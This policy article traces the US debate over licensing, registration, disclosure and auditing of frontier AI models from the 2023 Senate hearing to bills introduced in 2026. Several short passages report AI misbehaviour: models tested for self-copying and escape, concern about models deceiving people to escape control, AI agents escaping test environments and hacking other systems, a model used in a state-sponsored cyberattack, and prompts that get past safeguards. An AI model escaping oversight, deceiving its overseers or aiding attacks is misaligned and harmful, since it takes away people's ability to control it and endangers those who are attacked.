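# The 2023 US debate over licensing and auditing advanced AI

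## What was proposed in 2023

In 2023 American politicians, AI companies and scholars debated whether the government should license the most capable AI models and whether outsiders should audit them. These were general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, which the San Francisco company OpenAI had released that March and which could draft essays or working software on request. People in the debate often called them frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time that might also have dangerous abilities. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, but it did so voluntarily and to its own standards, and no American law required it to get permission for the release.

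### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Serious debate in Congress began on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a statement written by OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and read aloud by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches.

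Three witnesses followed: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the way companies build AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). However, the companies asked for rather different kinds of regulation.

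In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness which two or three rules they would make. Altman said he would create an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can take the licence away. He would also write safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before deployment; one of OpenAI's own tests checked whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other machines. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts, "not just from the company or the agency". Senator Lindsey Graham compared the proposal with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence. He asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman said it clearly should.

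Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models need a licence would be a compute threshold, which would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. He preferred a list of capabilities, such as being able to change a person's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Altman had asked for licences both to develop and to release models, but he did not discuss why a capability threshold would be harder to apply to development. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but it mostly finds out what the model can do afterwards. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had future systems in mind, and that the models of 2023 did not require a licensing agency.

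His written testimony was looser than his spoken words. On paper he proposed "licensing or registration". It looks like a small difference, but a company that registers only has to tell the government what it is doing, while a company that needs a licence has to wait for an answer. Altman's replies to Kennedy and Graham leave little doubt that in the room he was asking for a licence. The written wording left space for something much weaker. (When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the hearing was about winning the global race in AI.)

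Marcus wanted AI systems reviewed before mass release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new drugs before they can be sold. The developer would make a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. Unlike Altman, who wanted a model's abilities to trigger the review, Marcus wanted it to depend on how many people were about to get the system. He thought research should continue, and he could accept releasing a system to a million or even ten million people, but at 100 million, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also asked for a nimble monitoring agency that could recall products already in use, and for public money for safety research.

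Montgomery asked for what IBM called "precision regulation", which meant rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and anyone using AI for a high-risk purpose would have to assess its effects, including bias. Her example of this approach was the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. When Graham pressed her on whether the country needed a new agency, she said "I don't think so", but when he asked whether companies should need a licence to make these tools, she said "Some of them, potentially, yes." Her main worry was that waiting for a new agency would delay action on harms that existing regulators could already deal with. She was less opposed to an agency than her exchange with Graham suggests. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether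 she could imagine a need for a specialised agency alongside existing regulators, she said "absolutely".

Hirono identified a weakness in IBM's plan to regulate uses of AI. The same tool that writes a joke can write election disinformation. Rules for uses work well for products with a specific use, such as hiring software, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't choose what people do with it.

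### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

At the hearing, Hawley told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and that he would rather let people who were harmed sue the companies. But four months later he and Blumenthal published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which listed a licensing agency as its first proposal and the lawsuits he had favored as its second.

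The framework was an outline, not a bill. Blumenthal called it a "legislative blueprint" and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year later, the policy database AGORA still listed it as a proposal that had not been finalised or enacted, in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*.

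The senators' framework had five pillars, the first of which was licensing. In the text that Senator Blumenthal's office published, this pillar covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It addressed both Altman's concern and Montgomery's. It also went further than Altman's proposal, because he had wanted licences for models that came after GPT-4, which was already on sale. The senators set no computation or capability threshold for "sophisticated".

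To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. An independent oversight body would run the scheme. It could audit companies that applied for licences, and it would work with other enforcers, perhaps sharing its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also keep a public database of models and serious failures, and report on AI's effects on the economy, including jobs. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff would address, at least on paper, the complaint Hawley made in May.

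Under the senators' proposal, the agency would do the auditing, whereas Altman had asked for audits by people outside both the company and the agency. The senators did not spell out a power to revoke a licence, though a licence that depends on *maintaining* four programmes seems to imply one. They also did not settle who would write the tests, how long a decision could take, or whether each licence would cover a company or a single model.

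The other pillars went well beyond licensing:

- Legal accountability: the oversight body and private citizens could both take companies to court, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.
- National security: export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and the hardware behind them from China, Russia and other adversaries.
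- Transparency: developers would have to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it.
- Protection of consumers and children: people would get notice when AI made a decision about them, and a right to have a human review it. Generative AI for children would face strict limits.

### Four tools, and how they run together

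The framework contains all four tools that dominated the American debate. Although the tools differ, it does not distinguish very clearly between them.

Disclosure is a duty to tell the public, users or government specified facts about an AI system. Registration is a duty to enter a model or developer in a government record, without needing permission to proceed. Licensing bans an activity, such as training or releasing a model, unless the government has approved it. Auditing is a systematic check of whether a system or company meets stated requirements. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the developer and its customers.

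Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compared the usual form of each tool on three points.

| Tool | Does the public get the information? | Does government review or approve? | Does the duty come before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | No | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Licensing | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | No | Yes | No |

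Suppose a company, call it Larkspur, has finished training a general-purpose model and wants to start selling it on 1 June.

Under a disclosure law, Larkspur publishes a document along with the model. It describes the training data and lists the model's scores on public tests and its common errors. No official has to read the document first, so the release date doesn't change.

Under a registration law, Larkspur files papers with a government office before 1 June, describing the model's size, design, training method and training data. It may have to pay a fee, and it must update the entry if the model changes significantly. If it doesn't file, it faces a fine or a ban on selling. Once it has filed, it can sell the model. The entry gives officials useful information, but this law doesn't let them stop the sale, even if they find the entry alarming.

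Under a licensing law, Larkspur can't release its model until an agency approves it. The company applies and submits its test results (on whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, for example). The agency can approve, refuse or ask for more tests, and if it has the power Altman described, it can withdraw its approval later. If the law covers training as well as release, Larkspur would have had to apply long before, when it had only a plan and a computing budget.

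Under an audit rule, an auditor gets access to the model or the company's records and compares what it finds with a written standard. The timing of the audit can vary, and a bad result might lead to a fine or only an embarrassing report, depending on the rest of the law. The developer might not be the one who has to arrange the audit. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and makes the employer who uses the tool responsible for them, not the company that made it.

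If the registry could refuse Larkspur's entry, and selling unregistered models were still banned, Larkspur would need a licence, even if everyone went on calling it registration. Guha and colleagues note that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing. Under the FDA's rules for medical devices, for example, all manufacturers register and list their devices before selling them. The FDA then regulates the lowest-risk devices mainly after sale, but more dangerous devices may also need its approval first. The same registry is therefore only a record for some devices and a step towards a licence for others. Registration can also work partly as disclosure. People who act for foreign governments must register with the Justice Department and file copies of the material they hand out, which the public can read there.

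Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that companies must "register" with the oversight body, then referred a few lines later to "licensing requirements". Guha and colleagues list the senators' framework as an example of both registration and licensing. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, treated it as licensing, writing in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that developers of models like GPT-4 would have to apply for and receive a licence. That is probably the right reading, because the senators put "licensing regime" in the heading and attached conditions a company could fail to meet. But someone drafting a much weaker bill could have kept most of their wording, or used Altman's phrase "licensing or registration".

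### The Stanford paper

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* raises concerns about all four tools, including licensing. Its eleven authors come from law and computer science, and most are at Stanford University. Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence led the work, and the law professor Daniel Ho was the corresponding author. The group was not hostile to regulation as such, since another member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had co-written a call for a national registry of large AI models in July 2023. Guha and colleagues had a draft in 2023, and that November Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a short version for policymakers, *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023). The George Washington Law Review published the full article in December 2024.

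"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" takes its title from the worry that an AI system will pursue something other than what people wanted from it. The paper argues that laws about AI can also fail to do what people wanted. It examines whether the proposals would work if Congress passed them, not whether Congress could pass them.

Guha and colleagues start with two tests of feasibility. Technical feasibility depends on whether the methods needed to comply with a rule exist and whether experts agree on them. Blumenthal and Hawley, for instance, wanted AI companies to watermark deepfakes or mark them in some other technical way. A watermark here is a hidden signature in a model's output, and Guha and colleagues point out that experts were sharply divided over whether anyone could make one reliable, particularly for text. Institutional feasibility depends on whether government has the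 staff, expertise and authority to run the rule. On auditing, for example, they found that no federal agency was in a good position to audit AI systems, and that fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022.

A rule can pass both tests and still fail to reduce the harm it is meant to reduce. The paper calls this regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment. Lawmakers turn a value into an objective, companies then act to meet the objective, and either step can fail. In hiring, for example, the federal agency that polices job discrimination has a rule of thumb that treats it as a warning sign if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the majority's. Many companies made that figure the target for their software, and a common way to meet it is to discard any information that correlates strongly with traits such as race or sex. If that removes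 the best predictor of job performance, the company has met the objective, but its software has become less accurate without obviously becoming fairer.

Another problem is value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, where two aims of regulation cannot both be fully met. Marcus had told the senators that people more or less agreed on what they wanted from AI: transparency, privacy, freedom from bias and, above all, safety. But checking whether a system treats groups differently requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and privacy rules exist partly to stop organisations from collecting such data. American agencies have already faced this conflict. Under a presidential order, they had to check their own programmes for racial disparities, but the Privacy Act of 1974 limited the personal data they could hold, and 21 of 25 agencies reported data problems that hindered the work. An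 AI agency setting licence conditions would have to decide which aim to put first.

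## The case for requiring a licence

The May hearing and the senators' framework produced proposals for licensing but little sustained argument for it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that July, made the fullest argument. Its 24 authors worked at universities, policy institutes and a law firm, and at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have had to apply for licences. They did not necessarily agree with every claim in the paper.

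Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some general-purpose models could soon cause severe harm, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.
2. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer can't rule them out in advance.
3. Once a model is out, its developer may be unable to control it or take it back.
4. So someone has to check the model before its release, and companies checking themselves will probably not be enough.

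### Why the check has to come first

Besides weapons, Anderljung and colleagues worried about disinformation tailored to each reader, catastrophic cyberattacks, and models that deceive people to escape their control. They did not think any model on sale in 2023 could do harm on this scale. Their definition of a frontier model therefore covers models that *could* have such abilities, and they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. Because this concern is about future models, a harmless model from 2023 doesn't refute it, but nobody could confirm it in 2023 either.

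The claim about unexpected abilities had more evidence behind it. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add computation and data, but they are much worse at predicting particular skills. Language models had improved quite suddenly at tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers replied that the jumps came from the way people scored the tests. The argument for licensing can still hold if they are right, because a skill that grows smoothly will still surprise a developer who never thought to test for it.

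A model's abilities can also grow after release. Users discovered that a model often solves problems better if they tell it to reason step by step. Customers can train it further on their own data or connect it to a search engine. Reviewers can't test for techniques that nobody has invented yet, which makes it hard to rely on a review before release. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. They proposed that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. The agency would then have to keep each licence under review, much as Altman had suggested.

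Developers sometimes cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, of its language model LLaMA. Within a week people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. The most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, which meant that many more people could misuse a model than could build one.

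This argument is strong for open-weight and stolen models but weaker for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can switch off access. Even then, users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that other developers commonly matched or beat a new result within one or two years. Withdrawing a model may therefore not make its abilities unavailable for long.

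Rules for particular uses of AI, which IBM wanted, would reach hospitals and power companies but do little about criminals or hostile governments. Fines and lawsuits work if a company can pay for the damage, but Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models whose harms might be too serious to remedy afterwards. The case for a licence therefore probably depends mainly on how serious an AI accident could be. Leaving the matter to the courts is reasonable if the worst accident would resemble a large data breach, but no company could compensate the victims of one that resembled a pandemic.

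### Standards, information and enforcement

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first was a set of safety standards that government, industry, academics and civil society would develop together and update often. The second was giving regulators information about what developers were doing, through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third was a way to make companies comply.

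"Frontier AI Regulation", the main academic paper supporting licensing, discussed several ways to make companies follow safety standards. One was voluntary certification, which it said would probably be insufficient for frontier models. Another was to make the standards compulsory and let an authority fine companies that broke them. Licensing was the strictest. The paper considered it justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and said that requiring a licence for the systems of 2023 could create an excessive burden. This was more cautious than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would have covered models like GPT-4 straight away.

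An agency also needs something to check an application against. The authors sketched how the results of a risk assessment might determine what a developer could do:

- A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions would need no extra restrictions.
- An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights, might get closer monitoring for a year or so, because its risks are uncertain.
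- An assistant that helps develop vaccines, but could also help someone design a pathogen, would need strong safeguards, such as checks on who its users are.
- A model that could design a pandemic pathogen and arrange its manufacture should stay unreleased. Its developer should protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

Extreme cases would be easy to decide, but most licence applications would fall in between, and those decisions would depend on how good the tests are. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that in 2023 there was no robust set of tests for dangerous abilities, so they wanted governments to invest in standards first.

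### Licences to release and licences to train

A licence to release a model would work much like the drug approval Marcus had in mind, and the developer would have to continue meeting the safety standards to keep the licence.

Anderljung and colleagues gave separate reasons for also licensing development, meaning the training and testing of a model. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and employees can leak it. Companies also use new models internally and have outside workers test them, so a model can affect the world well before its launch. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer wants to use them to produce inventions and sell those instead. A rule that applies only at release would not cover these cases. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This strengthens the case for licensing development,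 since a check at release would have come too late.

To get a development licence, a company might have to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before it starts a training run. The paper acknowledged that approval at this stage is less common in other industries, but cited precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them. Most people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to security checks and inspections.

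A model's abilities are mostly unknown before training, so Anderljung and colleagues considered, as one option, basing development licences on a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model by then. The threshold is simple to apply, and a company that can afford that much computation can probably also afford the administrative costs of a licence. However, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so over time more dangerous models would fall below the threshold. They suggested lowering it as this happened. They also recognised that someone could download an open-weight model trained with just under the threshold and train it further.

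### Licences for algorithms, data centres and platforms

The idea of an approval agency for software predates ChatGPT. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that some learning algorithms were so hard to predict and explain that courts would struggle to deal with the harm they caused. He proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by complexity and danger, set standards for them, and approve the riskiest before they went on the market. Tutt was concerned with opaque software in general, including self-driving cars, so his argument doesn't depend on pandemics or on models escaping control.

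Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published nine days after the Senate hearing, proposed licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that host them. It also proposed that the operators of these data centres be required to know who was using them, as banks are under "know your customer" rules. A data centre is much easier to find than a piece of software, and an agency could inspect its security. But licensing data centres does nothing to control models that people can already run on their own machines, and Microsoft was itself one of the largest operators of such data centres.

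In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would have required the dominant technology platforms to get a licence from a new commission, which could revoke it for repeated and serious lawbreaking. People often mentioned this bill alongside the AI proposals, but it would have licensed companies because of their size and market power, whether or not they had any AI, so a small company with a very dangerous model would not have needed a licence. The case for the bill rests on competition, privacy and consumer protection, and is independent of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

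### How much danger do the models add?

Much of the early worry about biological weapons came from a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and suggested next steps, and the researchers concluded that language models would make such pathogens much more widely accessible.

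Guha and colleagues compared the results with what anyone could learn by browsing Wikipedia and found the pointers substantially similar. They also recalled that around 2010 people feared synthetic biology would soon let amateurs make viruses at home, but the feared attacks did not follow. They argued that if chatbots mostly repeat what is already in libraries, restricting them may do little to prevent an attack, and controlling laboratories and the suppliers of materials might be more effective.

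This was a good objection to the evidence of 2023 but a weaker one to the principle, because Anderljung and colleagues had also written that an ability counts as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. They supported screening synthetic DNA orders in addition to regulating models. The important question is whether the information would help anyone succeed in a laboratory, and neither the MIT exercise nor the Wikipedia comparison measured that.

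Later tests came closer to measuring this. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers the practical problem-solving that people normally learn in the lab. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

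In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported that 5.2 percent of the people with language models completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models it tested are now well behind the best. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's high score on a virology exam as proof that a beginner could use it to make a virus.

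The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. Unlike an encyclopaedia, an AI model can carry out an attack as well as describe one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The model did most of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of their targets. In April 2026 the company kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that this model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

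By late 2026, there was much stronger evidence than in 2023 that some models could do serious harm, although the evidence was clearer for hacking than for biology. The Mythos decision also suggests that checks before release can find problems worth acting on. But Anthropic ran those checks and acted on them voluntarily, and a licensing law would be meant for companies that would not.

### Approval bills in Congress

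Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that in their letter they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites and systems, and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

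Despite that language, their bill is milder than their 2023 framework. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least a million dollars a day. After testing, the developer would get a report on the risks, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a release because of bad results.

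The Senate bill would make cooperation with testing a condition of release, but it would not require approval, so a company that cooperated could still sell a model that did terribly in the tests. The bill could still lead to licensing, because within 360 days of enactment the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That may be right, but Congress would have to act for it to happen.

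The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as its latest action the following June. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. But by the time the two senators asked for their vote in September, Solender reported, the Speaker of the House had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election.

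In September 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. As of early December, a bad result could keep a model off the market under Schiff's bill but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's.

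Several other proposals would let the government block a model without requiring approval for every release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting such a bill, which would let companies challenge a decision in court. The choice between blocking and licensing matters most when the agency is slow or short of staff, because a company that needs a licence has to wait for the agency's decision, while one that faces only a possible block can release its model in the meantime.

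In July, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that deals more directly with the problem of recall. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This could help with a model on a company's own servers, but it is hard to see how a developer could keep that ability over an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

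The SAFE AI Act is the proposal closest to Anderljung and colleagues' argument for regulating development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November (Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and by early December it was a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

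## The case against licensing

Critics of licensing doubted that anyone could write the test a model would have to pass, or that the government could find people to run it. Many also suspected that the companies calling for licensing would benefit most from it. People could make these objections without believing that AI is safe. Guha and colleagues make the most careful version of the case, although some of their evidence comes from fields very different from AI, such as midwifery and plumbing.

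### Writing a test

A test before sale works best when it resembles the way people will use the product. Crash tests copy common kinds of road accident, but even they can miss things. Crash-test dummies have mostly had male anatomy, so men and women may not be equally safe in real crashes. A general-purpose model has no typical accident for a test to copy, because its developer doesn't know most of what people will do with it. Researchers often call such models "taskless".

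Anderljung and colleagues wanted to test models for dangerous abilities, regardless of how they would be used. This approach works reasonably well for a few catastrophic risks, and the tests for hacking and virology are much better than they were in 2023. It helps less with discrimination or bad medical advice, because those harms depend on where the model is used. A licence based on such tests would probably have to be narrower than the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, which also covered uses such as facial recognition.

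Companies can write criteria strict enough to stop their own products. In October 2026 Altman told POLITICO that OpenAI had paused a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's alignment assessment, which checks whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. But he would not give the measurements, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. A licensing agency would have to publish its criteria so that applicants know what to aim for. Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn what to ask for by first running "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision.

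Developers also change their models constantly, to fix bugs or keep up with events, and an update can alter a model's behaviour or open it to new attacks. The agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. If it requires too many applications, a company may put off a security fix to avoid the queue, but if it requires too few, the model people are using may soon be quite different from the one it approved.

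A compute threshold has its own problem, because the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built much of their argument on this in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Training an image-recognition system to the same standard, they noted, became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of the time, cost less than a million dollars to train. (That assumes cheap chip time. At the highest hourly rate they quote, the bill would be nearer $2.3 million, still far below what the leading models cost.)

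Suppose, for illustration, that the law sets a fixed threshold and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that the computation needed for some dangerous ability falls threefold every year. A developer that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to get that ability today would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the law would not cover it because its training would use only about a ninth of the threshold. If the computation needed fell only as fast as it did for image recognition, about 1.7-fold a year, the same ninefold drop would take about four years.

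Regulators can lower the threshold, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, but each reduction extends licensing to more developers, including universities and small companies. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would help for a few years at most, because eventually too many people could afford to build the model for any government to police them.

A delay of a few years might be worth having. New frontier models still use the most computation, so a threshold is quite good at catching an ability when it first appears, before anybody has prepared for it. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, a delay gives other companies time to fix theirs. A threshold is much worse at keeping an old ability scarce. Altman seems to accept this. In the October interview, he supported limits and testing for frontier models but opposed licences for models a generation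 or two behind, even if some bad things happened as a result. Whether that is reasonable depends on how bad those things are, since a model that can help someone start a pandemic is no safer after better models come out.

### Finding a regulator

A licensing agency would need expertise to write criteria, review applications, monitor licensed companies and sometimes revoke licences. Few new AI PhDs go into government, and much of the expertise government does have is in agencies that already regulate particular industries. On the day of Altman's 2023 testimony, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, tweeted that a general AI regulator would not understand the "intricacies of different industries", the Washington Examiner reported. Stanford HAI warned that a "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already had authority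 over AI. These are good objections to a single agency for all high-risk uses, but they matter less for one that assesses only whether a model could design a pathogen or bring down a power grid, because it would not need to know much about most industries.

Marcus wanted something like the FDA, which already licenses many medical devices that use AI. Guha and colleagues report that it authorised the first in 1995 and had authorised 950 by August 2024. The yearly number rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. This is strong evidence that an American agency can review AI products in large numbers. But a medical device has a stated purpose, such as spotting a particular disease on a scan, so the reviewers know what to test. The FDA's record is much weaker evidence that an agency could review a model like GPT-4.

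The FDA's speed is less encouraging. From 1986 to 1992, the median review of a new drug took 2.8 years. By 2018, the FDA had cut the median for standard applications to 10.1 months, though researchers found it may have done so by relying on less evidence. Even ten months is a long time in AI. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, and by mid-October it had built and paused GPT-6.1 Astra.

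The FDA has been exploring a way to handle updates through what it calls predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes certain future changes in its first application, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plans do not cover a move to a new setting or a different group of patients. An AI agency could do something similar by letting developers fix bugs without review and requiring a new review when a change might add a dangerous ability. But developers of general-purpose models often can't tell in advance which changes might do that.

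Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), identify other problems with the comparison to drug approval. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, and the risks may spread beyond a model's users. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while a model that helps with a cyberattack hurts people who have never used it. Carpenter and Ezell object to simply copying drug approval, but they leave open the possibility of some other form of approval.

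Supporters of licensing can reply that the agency would have very few applicants. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Altman told the senators in 2023 that hardly any companies could afford to train models like GPT-4, which he presented as an advantage for the regulator. Guha and colleagues doubted that the number would stay small, because developers had published many of their designs, the software for training models was free, and licences would need renewing. They are probably right if the agency keeps lowering its threshold to cover models of the same ability. If the threshold stays near the frontier, probably only the richest developers would meet it, and the agency might manage with a small, well-paid staff.

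In 2026 the Trump administration began holding back frontier models without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the administration had asked for access to be approved customer by customer. These decisions took weeks, so a wait of 2.8 years is not inevitable. But Fortune described a process with few rules and little transparency, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the officials had decided well. A licensing law might improve on that if it forced the government to write down its criteria.

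### Big companies and open models

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote in *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a licensing commission "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". EFF also rejected the idea that the country needed AI regulation to avoid a catastrophe, so it had little reason to accept leaving AI development to Big Tech.

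Narayanan and Kapoor argued that concentrating AI in a few companies could itself make it more dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may be unable to find a job anywhere. They also worried that a few providers would decide what people can say to a chatbot and influence what millions of users believe.

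Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the most sweeping case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, whether it is an AI model, a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safety would therefore keep the full models inside a few companies and let everyone else use them only through restricted services such as ChatGPT. Those companies could study the models, retrain them and use them to build better ones, so their advantage would grow. Others would try to steal the models or take control of the companies. Howard thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred rules for risky uses, checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and open models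 that millions of people could use to find and fix threats.

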